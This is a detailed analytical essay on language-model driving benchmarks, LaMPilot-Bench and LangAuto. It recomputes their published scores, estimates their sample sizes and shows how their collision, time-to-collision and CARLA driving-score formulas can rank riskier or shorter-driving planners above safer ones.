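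The smaller differences in the table are not reliable, because the tests probably used about 100 scenes each, not the 500 that Ma and colleagues describe. A single run of 500 scenes can only produce multiples of 0.2%, which rules out figures such as 15.3% and 74.5%. All the rates without human feedback, including those of the human and rule-based drivers, correspond to a whole number of successes out of 98, and all those with feedback correspond to a whole number out of 110.

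If so, GPT-4 Turbo's lead over GPT-4 without examples comes from two scenes. GPT-4's improvement would be from 83 successes out of 98 (84.7%) to 102 out of 110 (92.7%), a gain of 8 percentage points with a margin of error of about 9. Feedback may well have helped, but this result alone doesn't establish that.

All five models are now several generations old. Cui and colleagues repeat the 2023 results in their later survey without adding any newer models, although the survey covers driving systems from 2025. They say that even GPT-4's 0.9% collision rate is unacceptable for use on real roads.

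Current models have been tested on harder driving tasks than LaMPilot-Bench. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), general-purpose models steer a real Toyota Corolla from camera images, and GPT-6 Astra finished the 127 m course of traffic cones on its second attempt. The paper lists LaMPilot among the closest simulator experiments to its own. Results from 2023 models are probably a poor guide to how a current model would perform on LaMPilot-Bench.

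### What HighwayEnv leaves out

LaMPilot-Bench measures what the planner does when its information is correct. The planner gets a written description instead of camera images, so it never has to recognize anything, and the functions that find lanes and vehicles read them directly from the simulator. On a real road, a planner might miss a motorcycle in the next lane or misjudge its speed, and `is_safe_enter` would then give the wrong answer.

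Programs in LaMPilot-Bench can detect vehicles, lanes and stop signs but not pedestrians, so the benchmark can't test whether a car asked to turn right gives way to someone crossing the side road.

HighwayEnv's physics is also simple. The Farama Foundation's *Kinematics*, part of the simulator's documentation, describes a "kinematic bicycle model", which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel. The model calculates the car's path from its speed and steering angle, and leaves out tyre forces, weight and road surface. If a 5 m car travels at 30 m/s with its front wheels turned by 10 degrees, the simulated car stays on its curve at a sideways acceleration of at least 15 m/s², which would make a real car skid. A planner could therefore complete a lane change in HighwayEnv with a swerve that would be dangerous or impossible on a road.

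Cui and colleagues also tested the program-writing method in CARLA, which has more detailed roads and traffic. The planner covered 48.7% of its route length on average without examples, and 95.1% with 50 pieces of code saved from human feedback. The method can therefore work outside HighwayEnv, but the planner again received exact text descriptions instead of camera images, so it did not have to recognize the road itself.

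## How LaMPilot's driving score combines completion, collisions and time-to-collision

Ma and colleagues rank planners on LaMPilot-Bench by a composite, the LaMPilot driving score. It starts from the quality of each successful run:

run quality = 0.5 × TTC score + 0.3 × speed-variance score + 0.2 × time-efficiency score

Each part ranges from 0 to 100:

- The TTC score depends on the smallest time-to-collision with any other vehicle during the run. If that is above 2 seconds, the score is 100. Otherwise it is 100 − 1/TTC, with a minimum of 0.
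- The speed-variance score is 100 × (1 − *σ*/*σ*safe), again with a minimum of 0, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the car's speed during the run and *σ*safe is a limit that Ma and colleagues set by experiment.
- The time-efficiency score is 100 × (1 − *T*/60), where *T* is the number of seconds the car took. A run of 15 seconds gets 75.

A second formula combines all the runs:

LaMPilot driving score = success rate × mean quality of successful runs − 500 × collision rate

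The two rates are fractions, so a collision rate of 1% is 0.01 and lowers the score by 5 points. A run that times out adds nothing to the score. A run that ends in a crash also counts as a failure and raises the collision rate.

The weights and the penalty of 500 come from the paper's 2024 conference version. Cui and colleagues later reprinted the formulas for all three parts.

Ma and colleagues treat steady speed as a sign of safety, citing a 1989 study by Garber and Gadiraju. That study examined differences in speed between vehicles on the same road, whereas LaMPilot's score measures how much one car's speed changes over time. A planner therefore loses points for obeying "speed up" or braking to avoid a crash.

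### Recomputing the results

The results table gives the average of each part, so a reader can check the driving scores by hand. For GPT-4 without examples, the averages are 61.3 for TTC, 70.5 for speed variance and 74.0 for time efficiency. The mean run quality is 0.5 × 61.3 + 0.3 × 70.5 + 0.2 × 74.0 = 66.6. Multiplying this by GPT-4's completion rate of 72.4% gives 48.2, and subtracting 20.5 for its collision rate of 4.1% gives 27.7. The printed score is 28.5.

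The table below does the same for nine of the 18 rows. "Feedback" means the library of programs built with human comments.

| Planner | Completed | Collisions | Run quality | Before penalty | Penalty | Recomputed | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 98.0% | 0.0% | 88.9 | 87.1 | 0 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| IDM | 20.4% | 0.0% | 84.9 | 17.3 | 0 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| PaLM 2, no examples | 35.7% | 3.1% | 78.0 | 27.8 | 15.5 | 12.3 | 12.8 |
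| ChatGPT, no examples | 40.8% | 1.0% | 79.4 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 27.4 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 72.4% | 4.1% | 66.6 | 48.2 | 20.5 | 27.7 | 28.5 |
| Llama 2, three examples | 63.3% | 1.0% | 70.3 | 44.5 | 5.0 | 39.5 | 39.6 |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 83.7% | 4.1% | 73.1 | 61.2 | 20.5 | 40.7 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4, feedback | 92.7% | 0.9% | 70.8 | 65.7 | 4.5 | 61.2 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, feedback | 87.3% | 0.9% | 74.2 | 64.8 | 4.5 | 60.3 | 60.5 |

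For 16 of the 18 rows, the published formula gives a result within 0.8 points of the printed score, so it must be close to the formula that Ma and colleagues used. The two exceptions are the human driver, whose printed score is 2.5 points below the formula's result, and GPT-4 with feedback, whose score is 2.8 points above it. Cui and colleagues reprint both scores unchanged.

The GPT-4 score matters because it is the highest of any language model, and both papers highlight it. As printed, GPT-4 leads GPT-4 Turbo by 3.5 points. After recomputation, the lead is 0.9 points, much less than the points deducted for a single crash.

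### Seven completed commands for one crash

Each percentage point of collisions lowers the driving score by 5 points. Each percentage point of completion raises it by a hundredth of the mean run quality, or about 0.7 points for most of the language models. A planner can therefore offset an extra percentage point of collisions by completing about seven more percentage points of its tasks (5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 7.1).

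Suppose a cautious planner completes 80 of 100 commands without a crash, and a bolder one completes 88 but crashes once. If the mean run quality is 70 for both, the cautious planner scores 56.0, and the bolder one scores 56.6 after losing 5 points for the crash. The bolder planner ranks higher, although few passengers would accept a crash in exchange for eight more completed commands.

Something close to this happens in the published results. With three examples, ChatGPT collides four times as often as Llama 2 (4.1% against 1.0%) but has a slightly higher driving score (41.2 against 39.6). Its extra completions and slightly better run quality add 16.7 points to its score, and its extra collisions subtract 15.5.

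That order also depends on the size of the penalty. Ma and colleagues used 500 in their experiments, but a penalty of 540 would have put Llama 2 ahead.

The collision penalty is still large compared with the rest of the score. It cuts GPT-4's score by more than 40% when the model is given no examples, leaving it level with ChatGPT, which completed far fewer tasks (40.8% against 72.4%). If GPT-4 had crashed in 9.6% of its runs, its score would have been zero. The driving score therefore separates planners that crash often from those that rarely do, but it is much less useful for choosing between planners that crash in 1% and 4% of their runs, the range where most of the language models fall.

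A single large penalty can also hide how well a planner follows instructions. PaLM 2 without examples did what the passenger asked better than IDM, the rule-based driver that never receives the instruction, but collisions reduced its score to 12.8, below IDM's 17.3. With a collision penalty of 300, PaLM 2 would have ranked higher.

Every collision carries the same penalty, whether the car touches another at walking pace or hits it at 30 m/s. The penalty is also the same whether the planner caused the crash or could not have avoided it.

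Some other benchmarks don't let a planner offset a collision with points from other parts of the score. In *LANTERN* (2026), a CARLA benchmark that gives planners hazard warnings, a planner that collides fails a pass-or-fail condition instead of losing points. The CARLA driving score multiplies route completion by a factor that shrinks with each collision.

### A close call costs almost nothing

Cui and colleagues use 1/TTC in the TTC score because the penalty then grows without limit as TTC approaches zero, so near-collisions are "penalized far more severely" than slightly unsafe moments. They compare this to control barrier functions, a method from robotics for keeping a machine out of dangerous states.

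In relative terms they are right, since a TTC of 0.1 seconds costs 20 times as much as one of 2 seconds. But the penalty at 2 seconds is only half a point out of 100, so 20 times as much is still small:

| Smallest TTC in the run | TTC score | Run quality lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 99.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 s | 99 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 s | 98 | 1 |
| 0.1 s | 90 | 5 |
| 0.05 s | 80 | 10 |
| 0.02 s | 50 | 25 |
| 0.01 s or less | 0 | 50 |

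A human driver needs roughly a second to react to a sudden danger, so a TTC of half a second is already an emergency. The planner loses one point of run quality for it, the same as for taking three seconds longer, because it loses a third of a point in time efficiency for each extra second. If the passenger asks for a lane change, a planner that waits four seconds for a safe gap therefore gets a slightly lower run quality than one that cuts in with a TTC of half a second, if the two drives are otherwise the same.

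*iPad* (2025) scores TTC more strictly than LaMPilot-Bench does. It gives a planner's candidate path a TTC score of zero if the projected TTC falls below 1 second at any point in the next three seconds. On LaMPilot-Bench, a planner whose TTC falls that low for a moment still gets a TTC score of about 99.

LaMPilot's TTC formula may make close calls look even milder. It uses the two vehicles' positions, which HighwayEnv measures at their centres. When one 5 m car hits another from behind, their centres are still 5 m apart. Suppose the ego vehicle cuts in 2.5 m ahead of a car going 5 m/s faster. The driver behind has to brake immediately at 5 m/s² to avoid a crash. At these speeds the bumpers would meet in 0.5 seconds, but the centres are 7.5 m apart, so the formula gives 1.5 seconds and a TTC score of 99.3.

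For the same reason, a near miss between two cars in one lane rarely gets a low score. If the gap is closing at 10 m/s, the formula still gives a time-to-collision of 0.5 seconds when the cars collide, so every run that avoids a crash scores at least 98.

### Where averages of 61 to 93 could come from

If close calls lower the TTC score so little, the averages should all be near 100. In the results table they range from 61.3, for GPT-4 without examples, to 93.4, for the human driver. An average of 61.3 would require a typical TTC of about 0.026 seconds, or a distance of 26 cm at a closing speed of 10 m/s. It is hard to believe that GPT-4 came that close to another vehicle in run after run but crashed in only 4.1% of them.

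The formula itself suggests a better explanation. For the ego vehicle at position **p**₀ with velocity **v**₀, and another vehicle at **p**ᵢ with velocity **v**ᵢ, Ma and colleagues define

TTC = −(**p**₀ − **p**ᵢ) · (**v**₀ − **v**ᵢ) / |**v**₀ − **v**ᵢ|²

The formula gives the time until the two vehicles are closest to each other, whether or not they will touch. In a single lane this hardly matters, because the closest they can get is a collision. But when one car passes another in the next lane, the formula gives a value close to zero even if the pass is safe.

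For example, the ego vehicle might be driving at 25 m/s in the left lane and passing a car that is doing 20 m/s in the right lane:

1. When the ego vehicle is 20 m behind, the formula gives 20/5 = 4 seconds, and the TTC score would be 100.
2. At 5 m behind, it gives 1 second, for a score of 99.
3. At half a metre behind, it gives 0.1 seconds, for a score of 90.
4. Once the ego vehicle is ahead, the value is negative, and the evaluator ignores it.

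The two cars were not going to collide, because there was always a lane's width between them. Cui and colleagues define the formula with speeds along the road only, which gives the same values here.

The evaluator keeps the smallest positive time-to-collision across all time steps, so the final score depends on the timing of the last step before the cars draw level. If it checks ten times a second, that last value can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1 seconds. Shifting the time steps by a few hundredths of a second might change the score for the same overtaking manoeuvre from 90 to 0. The average score over all possible timings is 67.

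Runs in which the ego vehicle passes one car would then average about 67, and runs with no passing would score close to 100. Mixing the two can produce almost any average in the published range. An average of 70 would mean that about nine in ten successful runs included a pass, and an average of 93 that about two in ten did. The score drops in the same way when a faster car passes the ego vehicle in the next lane or when oncoming traffic goes by on the other side of the road.

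Some of the results fit this explanation. IDM, which never changes lanes, averages 92.8. MOBIL averages 82.8 and probably passes more cars, since it does change lanes. The human driver's result fits less well, because the human completed nearly every task, presumably including the overtaking ones, and still averaged 93.4. The evaluator may also have used a somewhat different calculation from the published one.

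If the explanation is right, the TTC score has little to do with safety. A planner that nearly causes a rear-end crash gets about 99, while one that overtakes with plenty of room gets anything from 0 to 90. This strongly affects the results because the TTC score has the highest weight and varies the most between planners. Without examples, GPT-4's average TTC score is 22.6 points lower than ChatGPT's. At GPT-4's completion rate, that difference lowers its driving score by about 8 points, more than one extra percentage point of collisions would.

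One way to avoid the problem is to measure TTC only for a vehicle that poses a real danger. *LANTERN* measures it only for the vehicle that creates the planned hazard, from the warning until the hazard has passed.

### Dangerous failures drop out

The average TTC score covers only successful runs, so multiplying it by the success rate is the same as averaging over all runs and counting each failure as zero. A failed run therefore has the same effect on this part of the score however the car behaved, and only a collision lowers the score further.

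Suppose two planners each complete 80 of 100 commands without a collision, with a mean run quality of 70. In its 20 failures, one planner waits at a junction for a gap in traffic until time runs out. The other pulls out in front of cars, forces them to brake hard, and then misses its turn. Both planners score 56 and have the same values in every column of the results table.

Averaging over successes also makes it hard to compare planners that complete different tasks. IDM's 92.8 is based on only a fifth of the tasks, and the human driver's 93.4 on almost all of them.

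The same effect can make a planner look less safe as it improves. When Llama 2 received three examples, its completion rate tripled, but its average TTC score fell from 92.8 to 68.3, which Ma and colleagues mark in their table as a deterioration. Llama 2 may still have driven the original tasks exactly as before. The newly completed tasks would then have an average TTC score of about 57, and the overall average would have fallen only because these harder tasks now counted. To find out whether the driving changed, a tester would have to compare the same tasks before and after, or report TTC for every run, including failures.

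### One crash or four

The collision rates reflect very few crashes. Like the completion rates, they are consistent with the inferred totals of 98 runs without feedback and 110 with it. If those totals are right, the rates of 1.0%, 3.1% and 4.1% without feedback correspond to one, three and four crashes, and the 0.9% rate for the models with feedback corresponds to one.

The next table gives the 95% confidence interval for each collision rate, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. The intervals use the exact binomial method and assume that the inferred run counts are correct and the runs are independent. The last column converts each interval into points of driving score.

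| Printed rate | Crashes (inferred) | 95% interval | Penalty over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0% | 0 of 98 | 0 to 3.7% | 0 to 18 points |
| 0.9% | 1 of 110 | 0.02 to 5.0% | 0.1 to 25 points |
| 1.0% | 1 of 98 | 0.03 to 5.6% | 0.1 to 28 points |
| 3.1% | 3 of 98 | 0.6 to 8.7% | 3 to 43 points |
| 4.1% | 4 of 98 | 1.1 to 10.1% | 6 to 51 points |

GPT-4 without examples scored 48.2 before the penalty. With four crashes in 98 runs, its true score could be anywhere from about 43 to slightly below zero, even if its completion rate and run quality were known exactly. The scores of planners with no crashes are also uncertain, because a planner that crashes in 3% of its runs would get through 98 runs without a crash about one time in 20.

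With three examples each, ChatGPT crashed four times and Llama 2 crashed once. If the two were equally likely to crash, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 37% of the time. So the results don't establish that ChatGPT was the more dangerous planner, but they do show that the driving score would rank it higher even if it was.

A single crash lowers the score by 5.1 points over 98 runs and by 4.5 points over 110. Many of the gaps in the table are smaller than that. With three examples, GPT-4 leads GPT-4 Turbo by 3.3 points, so one more crash would have put GPT-4 behind.

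Pooling the language models gives somewhat firmer evidence that feedback reduced collisions than any single row does. Without feedback, the models crashed 21 times in 980 runs (2.1%), and with feedback 4 times in 550 (0.7%). If feedback had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 20. The models probably drove the same scenes, so their crashes are not fully independent and the evidence is weaker than that.

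Running all 500 test scenes would have helped a great deal, because a tester needs about 420 runs of each planner to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that crashes in 1% of its runs from one that crashes in 4%. But showing with 95% confidence that a planner crashes less than once in a thousand commands would take about 3,000 runs without a crash.

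## LangAuto: driving by language instruction in CARLA

LangAuto requires more of a planner than LaMPilot-Bench because the planner must perceive the road itself and choose where the car goes several times a second. Shao and colleagues released the benchmark in December 2023, the same month as LaMPilot-Bench, and presented it at the same conference in 2024.

### How LMDrive learned to follow instructions

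LMDrive, the planner introduced with LangAuto, is built around a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each frame of camera and lidar data produces 406 pieces of visual information, far too many to keep for a whole manoeuvre, so a smaller network condenses them to four. The language model receives the instruction and up to 40 condensed frames.

A rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's information produced the training data by driving 2,500 routes in eight towns. Software cut the recordings into about 64,000 clips of 2 to 20 seconds and gave each one an instruction that matched what the driver had done, such as "Hang a left at the next crossroads". As in doScenes, the driver had never received the instruction. The dataset has 56 kinds of navigation instructions and warnings, and ChatGPT supplied eight wordings for each navigation instruction.

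### Routes and tracks

The test routes run through the same eight towns, in 16 combinations of weather and daylight. Shao and colleagues divide them by length:

| Routes | Length | Average length | Instructions per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (LangAuto) | Over 500 m | 636 m | 20.3 |
| Short (LangAuto-Short) | 150 to 500 m | 306 m | 10.8 |
| Shortest (LangAuto-Tiny) | Under 150 m | 122 m | 5.1 |

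The car's position determines which instruction the planner receives. A new instruction arrives every 24 to 31 m on average, so the planner rarely has to retain directions or plan far ahead.

Two further tracks change the text. One of them, the Notice track, adds warnings when a hazard appears, such as "Watch for walkers up front". The infraction score starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic violation. With the warnings, LMDrive's score improved from 0.81 to 0.87, and the car hit other vehicles about half as often per kilometre. This is good evidence that the text affects how LMDrive drives. But a warning about a red light also gives the planner information it would otherwise have to detect, and LMDrive may just slow down whenever any warning arrives. A run with irrelevant warnings would help to separate these explanations.

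The Sequential track merges 10% of the instructions into longer ones with two or three steps, so the planner must keep track of which steps it has finished. LMDrive's CARLA driving score on long routes fell from 36.2 to 34.0, and that of a version with a different language model fell from 34.0 to 31.9. Both drops are smaller than the spread between repeated runs of the ordinary track. But most instructions are unchanged, so even serious difficulty with the merged ones might lower the average only slightly.

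### Staying on the route counts as obeying

Each segment of a fixed LangAuto route corresponds to one instruction, so the benchmark tests whether a car follows instructions by checking whether it stays close to the route, rather than by using goal conditions like those of LaMPilot-Bench. If the car strays too far, the run ends and the car gets no credit for the remaining distance.

This works well for turns, because a car that goes left when told to go right, or takes the wrong exit from a roundabout, soon leaves the route. It works badly for commands about speed or manner. A planner can ignore "Hit the brakes, stop now", which is on the instruction list, and still stay on the route, because the route specifies a path but not a speed. LaMPilot-Bench does check whether the car reaches a requested speed. If LangAuto's tolerance is wider than a lane, a planner can also ignore "switch to left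 lane" without ending the run.

Between junctions, a planner can stay on the route without using the instruction, because it only has to follow the road. It can also understand the instruction and still leave the route by steering too wide on a bend, which can put the car in the same place as a wrong turn would.

The CARLA driving score makes this even harder to judge, because it also depends on infractions. Shao and colleagues trained one version of LMDrive on data without warnings. On short routes, it completed 67.1% of the distance, against 60.0% for the standard version, but its driving score was lower (45.2 against 50.6) because it committed more infractions. Route completion is more informative than the driving score about instruction following.

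### Misleading commands

Roughly 5% of the time, LangAuto gives the planner a misleading command for one or two seconds, such as to change lanes on a single-lane road or exit a roundabout where there is none. The planner should drive safely until the next correct command arrives.

LMDrive can refuse an instruction only by flagging it as finished. In the training data, Shao and colleagues marked each misleading command as completed after about a second so that the planner would learn to drop it. A passenger therefore could not tell from the flag whether the car had carried out a command or rejected it.

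The benchmark doesn't separately score whether a planner rejects misleading commands. A planner that obeys one loses points only if the car then leaves the route or commits an infraction. A planner that reacts slowly may also pass, because the command disappears before it has responded. If the 5% refers to the share of instructions, a long route contains about one misleading command and three out of four of the shortest routes contain none, so a planner could be poor at rejecting them and still score well. Shao and colleagues show one example in which LMDrive, told to turn right from a left-only lane, successfully slows down and keeps to a legal path, but they don't report how often it succeeds.

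### The original results

Shao and colleagues tested LMDrive with six language models. The table gives the mean CARLA driving score and the spread over three runs for four of them.

| Language model | Long | Short | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised | 10.7 ± 3.8 | 14.2 ± 4.4 | 20.1 ± 4.1 |
| LLaMA | 31.3 ± 1.5 | 42.8 ± 7.2 | 52.2 ± 5.3 |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 34.0 ± 3.8 | 47.0 ± 4.3 | 59.0 ± 2.6 |
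| LLaVA-v1.5 | 36.2 ± 2.3 | 50.6 ± 1.7 | 66.5 ± 3.6 |

LLaVA, which had been trained on images as well as text, scored highest on all three route lengths. Its lead over Vicuna is clear on the shortest routes but within the spread of scores on the long ones.

The randomly initialised model shows that pretraining matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of language. The language model also processes the camera and lidar information used to predict waypoints, so a random one would make the driving worse even if the car needed no instructions. The random model's infraction score on long routes was 0.63, against 0.81 for LLaVA, which suggests that it drove badly as well as in the wrong direction.

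LMDrive's lower scores on long routes don't show that it loses track of longer series of instructions, because length alone could explain them. Suppose something ends the run at random, on average once every 233 m, and every route has the average length for its group. The car would then complete an average of 78% of the distance on the shortest routes, 56% on the short ones and 34% on the long ones. LMDrive completed 77.9%, 60.0% and 46.5%, so it did better on long routes than it would have with a constant risk of failure.

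### Longer instructions and unfamiliar towns

*AD-H* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses two models. A large one turns the instruction and images into a short command such as "Make a slight left turn", and a small one converts that command into waypoints. The best version scored 44.0 on long routes, 56.1 on short ones and 77.5 on the shortest.

LangAuto also has two harder versions. In LangAuto-Long-Horizon, the planner receives one instruction at the start of a short drive and nothing afterwards. An example is "Go straight until you see a turning point with palm trees ahead", followed by a right turn. The instructions mention landmarks because neither planner tracks how much of an instruction it has carried out.

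LMDrive scored 49.1 on this version and AD-H 62.1. Zhang and colleagues take the difference as evidence that AD-H handles long instructions better. But AD-H already led by 11 points on the ordinary version of these routes, and its lead grew by only two points. Both planners lost between 15 and 18 points, so the long instructions were hard for both, and AD-H's division of labour did little to reduce the drop.

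The sample may also be very small. LMDrive came to a needless standstill on 56.25% of the shortest routes and AD-H on 12.5%. Those percentages would result from 9 and 2 routes out of 16. The list of example instructions for the long-horizon version also has 16 entries. If there are only 16 routes, one route can change the average by up to 6 points.

LangAuto-Novel-Environment removes the overlap between training and test towns. Zhang and colleagues retrained LMDrive and AD-H on data from only one town and tested them in the other seven. LMDrive scored 46.0 and AD-H 59.9. AD-H keeps its lead in unfamiliar towns, but the result doesn't show how much the unfamiliarity lowered either score, because there are no scores for fully trained planners on the same routes.

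### The same route in different words

*ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) tests the effect of changing only the instruction, which none of the results above show. It runs the test on LMDrive and on BEVDriver, a 2025 planner with a similar design. It keeps the route, weather, traffic density and random seed fixed and rewrites each instruction in four ways, with eight variants of each. Because the route is fixed, the scoring also stays the same. The table shows the CARLA driving scores, with example rewrites of "Proceed ahead and make a left turn".

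| Instruction | LMDrive, shortest | LMDrive, long | BEVDriver, shortest | BEVDriver, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 35.6 | 70.2 | 48.9 |
| Reworded: "Just up ahead, take a left" | 55.5 | 40.8 | 61.2 | 43.3 |
| Vague: "Make a turn up ahead" | 55.2 | 28.5 | 60.4 | 31.3 |
| Noisy: "turm left at the junciton" | 56.0 | 45.1 | 69.7 | 42.8 |
| Contradictory: "Ignore the navigation and turn right" | 36.8 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 34.7 |

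The contradictory instructions nearly halve both planners' scores on the shortest routes. A planner that ignored the text would score about the same in every row, so the drop is strong evidence that both planners use the text to choose a direction. Hamid and colleagues treat the drop as a weakness, because a false message could send the car the wrong way. The drop could equally reflect good instruction following. A passenger who says "turn right instead" wants the car to turn right, but LangAuto would end the run for leaving the route.

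The vague instructions are also hard to interpret. "Make a turn up ahead" doesn't give a direction, so even a perfect planner would have to guess, since it can't ask for clarification in the benchmark. The reworded instructions are a fairer test because they keep the original meaning. LMDrive loses 15 points on them on the shortest routes, even though it was trained on several wordings of each instruction.

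Some results on long routes are hard to explain as effects of language. Misspelled or badly punctuated instructions raised LMDrive's score by 9.4 points, but the score fell by 5.0 points when GPT-4o wrote the noisy versions instead of a fixed set of templates. Chance probably explains much of this. Two runs with the same seed start the same way, but if the car reaches a junction half a second later in one of them, it may meet different traffic and the runs diverge. Differences of a few points on long routes are therefore weak evidence about the effect of wording.

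BEVDriver's baseline figures exactly match its previously published scores (48.9 overall, 59.7% route completion and an infraction score of 0.82 on long routes). Hamid and colleagues may have copied them instead of running BEVDriver on the original instructions themselves. If so, part of its apparent drop in performance could come from differences between the two test set-ups.

ICR-Drive also gives an example of why the infraction score is a poor measure of instruction following. With vague instructions on long routes, BEVDriver's route completion fell from 59.7% to 32.0%, while its infraction score improved from 0.82 to 0.95. The car left the route early and had less time to break rules.

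### Published scores and repeated tests

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the published scores. Schmidt, Fedurko and colleagues (2026), in *LAD-Drive*, ran the released version of LMDrive and got 26.8 on long routes instead of 36.2. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) reports almost the same figure, 27.5, and an even larger gap for BEVDriver:

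| Planner | Long | Short | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive, published | 36.2 | 50.6 | 66.5 |
| LMDrive, run for LAD-Drive | 26.8 | 41.3 | 60.7 |
| LMDrive, run for the traffic-light study | 27.5 | 41.5 | 52.2 |
| BEVDriver, published | 48.9 | 66.7 | 70.2 |
| BEVDriver, run for the traffic-light study | 28.7 | 42.2 | 63.2 |

In the published results, BEVDriver leads LMDrive by 12.7 points on long routes, but when the same team ran both, the lead was 1.3 points. Hamid and colleagues, however, got 35.6 for LMDrive, close to the original score. The set-up evidently affects scores as much as many reported improvements do.

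A low LangAuto score can be partly a steering problem, even when the run ends because the car has "violated the instruction". Schmidt and colleagues retuned the controller that turns LMDrive's waypoints into steering, gave the model a fixed memory of 40 frames, and trained it further. Its mean score over the three route lengths rose from 42.9 to 60.6. Their own planner, LAD-Drive, which first estimates which manoeuvre is needed and then refines a set of possible paths, reached 68.2. About 70% of the total improvement came before they changed the planner's design.

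Comparison tables can also contain errors. *LMGenDrive* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists LMDrive's score on long routes as 10.7, which is the result for the randomly initialised version. LMGenDrive scores 62.2, which is almost six times the LMDrive score in the table but only 1.7 times the score originally reported. The AD-H paper gives BEVDriver the same nine figures as LMDrive.

### The best current results

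Two planners now lead on LangAuto. LMGenDrive uses cameras without lidar and learns to generate both a path to drive and video of what will happen next. Removing the video generator lowered its score on long routes from 62.2 to 53.4. The other planner is an extension of LAD-Drive by the same group, presented in *Expand-and-Prune* (Schmidt, Fedurko and colleagues, October 2026). Without retraining, the extension adds candidate paths for the manoeuvre the planner predicts is needed, keeps some from the previous moment, and discards the weaker ones.

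| Planner | Long | Short | Shortest | Mean | Mean route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD-Drive | 49.8 | 71.3 | 83.5 | 68.2 | 74.5% |
| LMGenDrive | 62.2 | 77.1 | 84.1 | 74.5 | 85.0% |
| LAD-Drive with Expand-and-Prune | 58.9 | 83.4 | 85.4 | 75.9 | 81.1% |

Expand-and-Prune has the highest mean score, but LMGenDrive scores higher on long routes and stays on the route for longer overall. LMGenDrive's scores vary by 3 to 4 points between runs, so the 1.4-point difference in mean score doesn't establish which planner is better.

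The Expand-and-Prune figure is probably also a little too high, because its developers chose the settings by comparing scores on LangAuto itself. Adding 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 paths gave mean scores of 71.1, 69.6, 72.1, 71.3 and 71.2. These scores show no clear trend, so 30 may have scored highest partly by chance. The developers chose the settings for the other two steps in the same way.

Both planners complete far more of their routes than LMDrive did, which they could not do if they regularly took wrong turns. Finding out how much of the gain comes from understanding instructions better, rather than from seeing and steering better, would require a test with opposite commands in the same scene, such as the one You and colleagues have since run on LMDrive.

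## What the CARLA driving score counts and what it conceals

LangAuto ranks planners by the CARLA driving score, which CARLA's developers created for their own public competition, the CARLA Leaderboard. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* gives the formula for one route:

CARLA driving score = route completion × infraction score

Route completion is a percentage. The infraction score starts at 1, and every infraction multiplies it by a factor:

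| Infraction | Factor |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |

Driving off the road has no fixed factor. The car gets no credit for that part of the route but loses nothing more.

The run continues after a collision. It ends early if the car strays more than 30 m from the route, does nothing for 180 seconds of simulated time, or takes too long, or if the software fails. The car still keeps its credit for the distance covered. Since 30 m is more than eight lane widths, ignoring a lane-change command does not end the run if LangAuto uses the same limit.

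Three very different runs get similar scores:

- A car finishes the route but hits a pedestrian: 100 × 0.5 = 50.
- A car finishes the route but runs two red lights: 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49.
- A car commits no infractions but stops after 45% of the route: 45 × 1 = 45.

The car that hit a pedestrian scores highest. The third car gets the same score whether it ignored an instruction and left the route or refused to enter a dangerous junction.

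A planner's overall score is the mean of its route scores, so a reader can't reproduce it exactly from the other averages. On LangAuto's long routes, LMDrive's best version has a mean route completion of 46.5% and a mean infraction score of 0.81. These multiply to 37.7, but its CARLA driving score is 36.2. Readers can't use CARLA's own sample output to check the formula either. It shows a car that covered 25.4% of a route and ran one red light, which should score 17.8, but the printed score is 20.32, which matches the penalty for running a stop sign instead.

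### LMDrive's infractions per kilometre

Shao and colleagues also report how often two versions of LMDrive committed each infraction, with and without the Notice track's warnings. All figures except the infraction score are per kilometre driven.

| | LLaVA | LLaVA, with warnings | Vicuna | Vicuna, with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles hit | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Pedestrians hit | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
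| Fixed objects hit | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Red lights run | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.18 | 0.56 |
| Times off the road | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Times stuck | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Infraction score | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The LLaVA version has an infraction score of 0.81, even though it hits something about every 1.2 km and runs a red light about every 1.1 km. The score stays high because the car covers only about 300 m of an average long route, and most runs end before it can commit many infractions.

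The same effect makes it hard to compare the two versions. Vicuna has the better infraction score without warnings (0.85 against 0.81) but runs more red lights per kilometre (1.18 against 0.92). It hits slightly fewer vehicles and fixed objects, which partly explains the difference. But it also covers less of the route length, 39.0% against 46.5%, or roughly 250 m per route against 300 m.

A rough calculation separates the two causes. Each infraction removes a share of the score, for example 30% for running a red light and 40% for hitting a vehicle. Multiplying each infraction's rate by its share and summing gives a penalty rate of 0.60 per kilometre for LLaVA and 0.64 for Vicuna, so Vicuna does slightly worse over the same distance. If infractions happen at random, the expected infraction score after *d* kilometres is e^(−rate × *d*), which gives 0.84 for LLaVA and 0.85 for Vicuna over the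 distances they drove. If Vicuna had driven as far as LLaVA, its expected score would have been 0.83, below LLaVA's.

This calculation leaves out driving off the road, which LLaVA does more often. That may explain why its printed score is lower than 0.84. The infraction scores also vary between runs, by 0.03 for LLaVA and 0.06 for Vicuna, so the results don't establish which version is safer. They do show that a per-route infraction score favours a planner that stops sooner.

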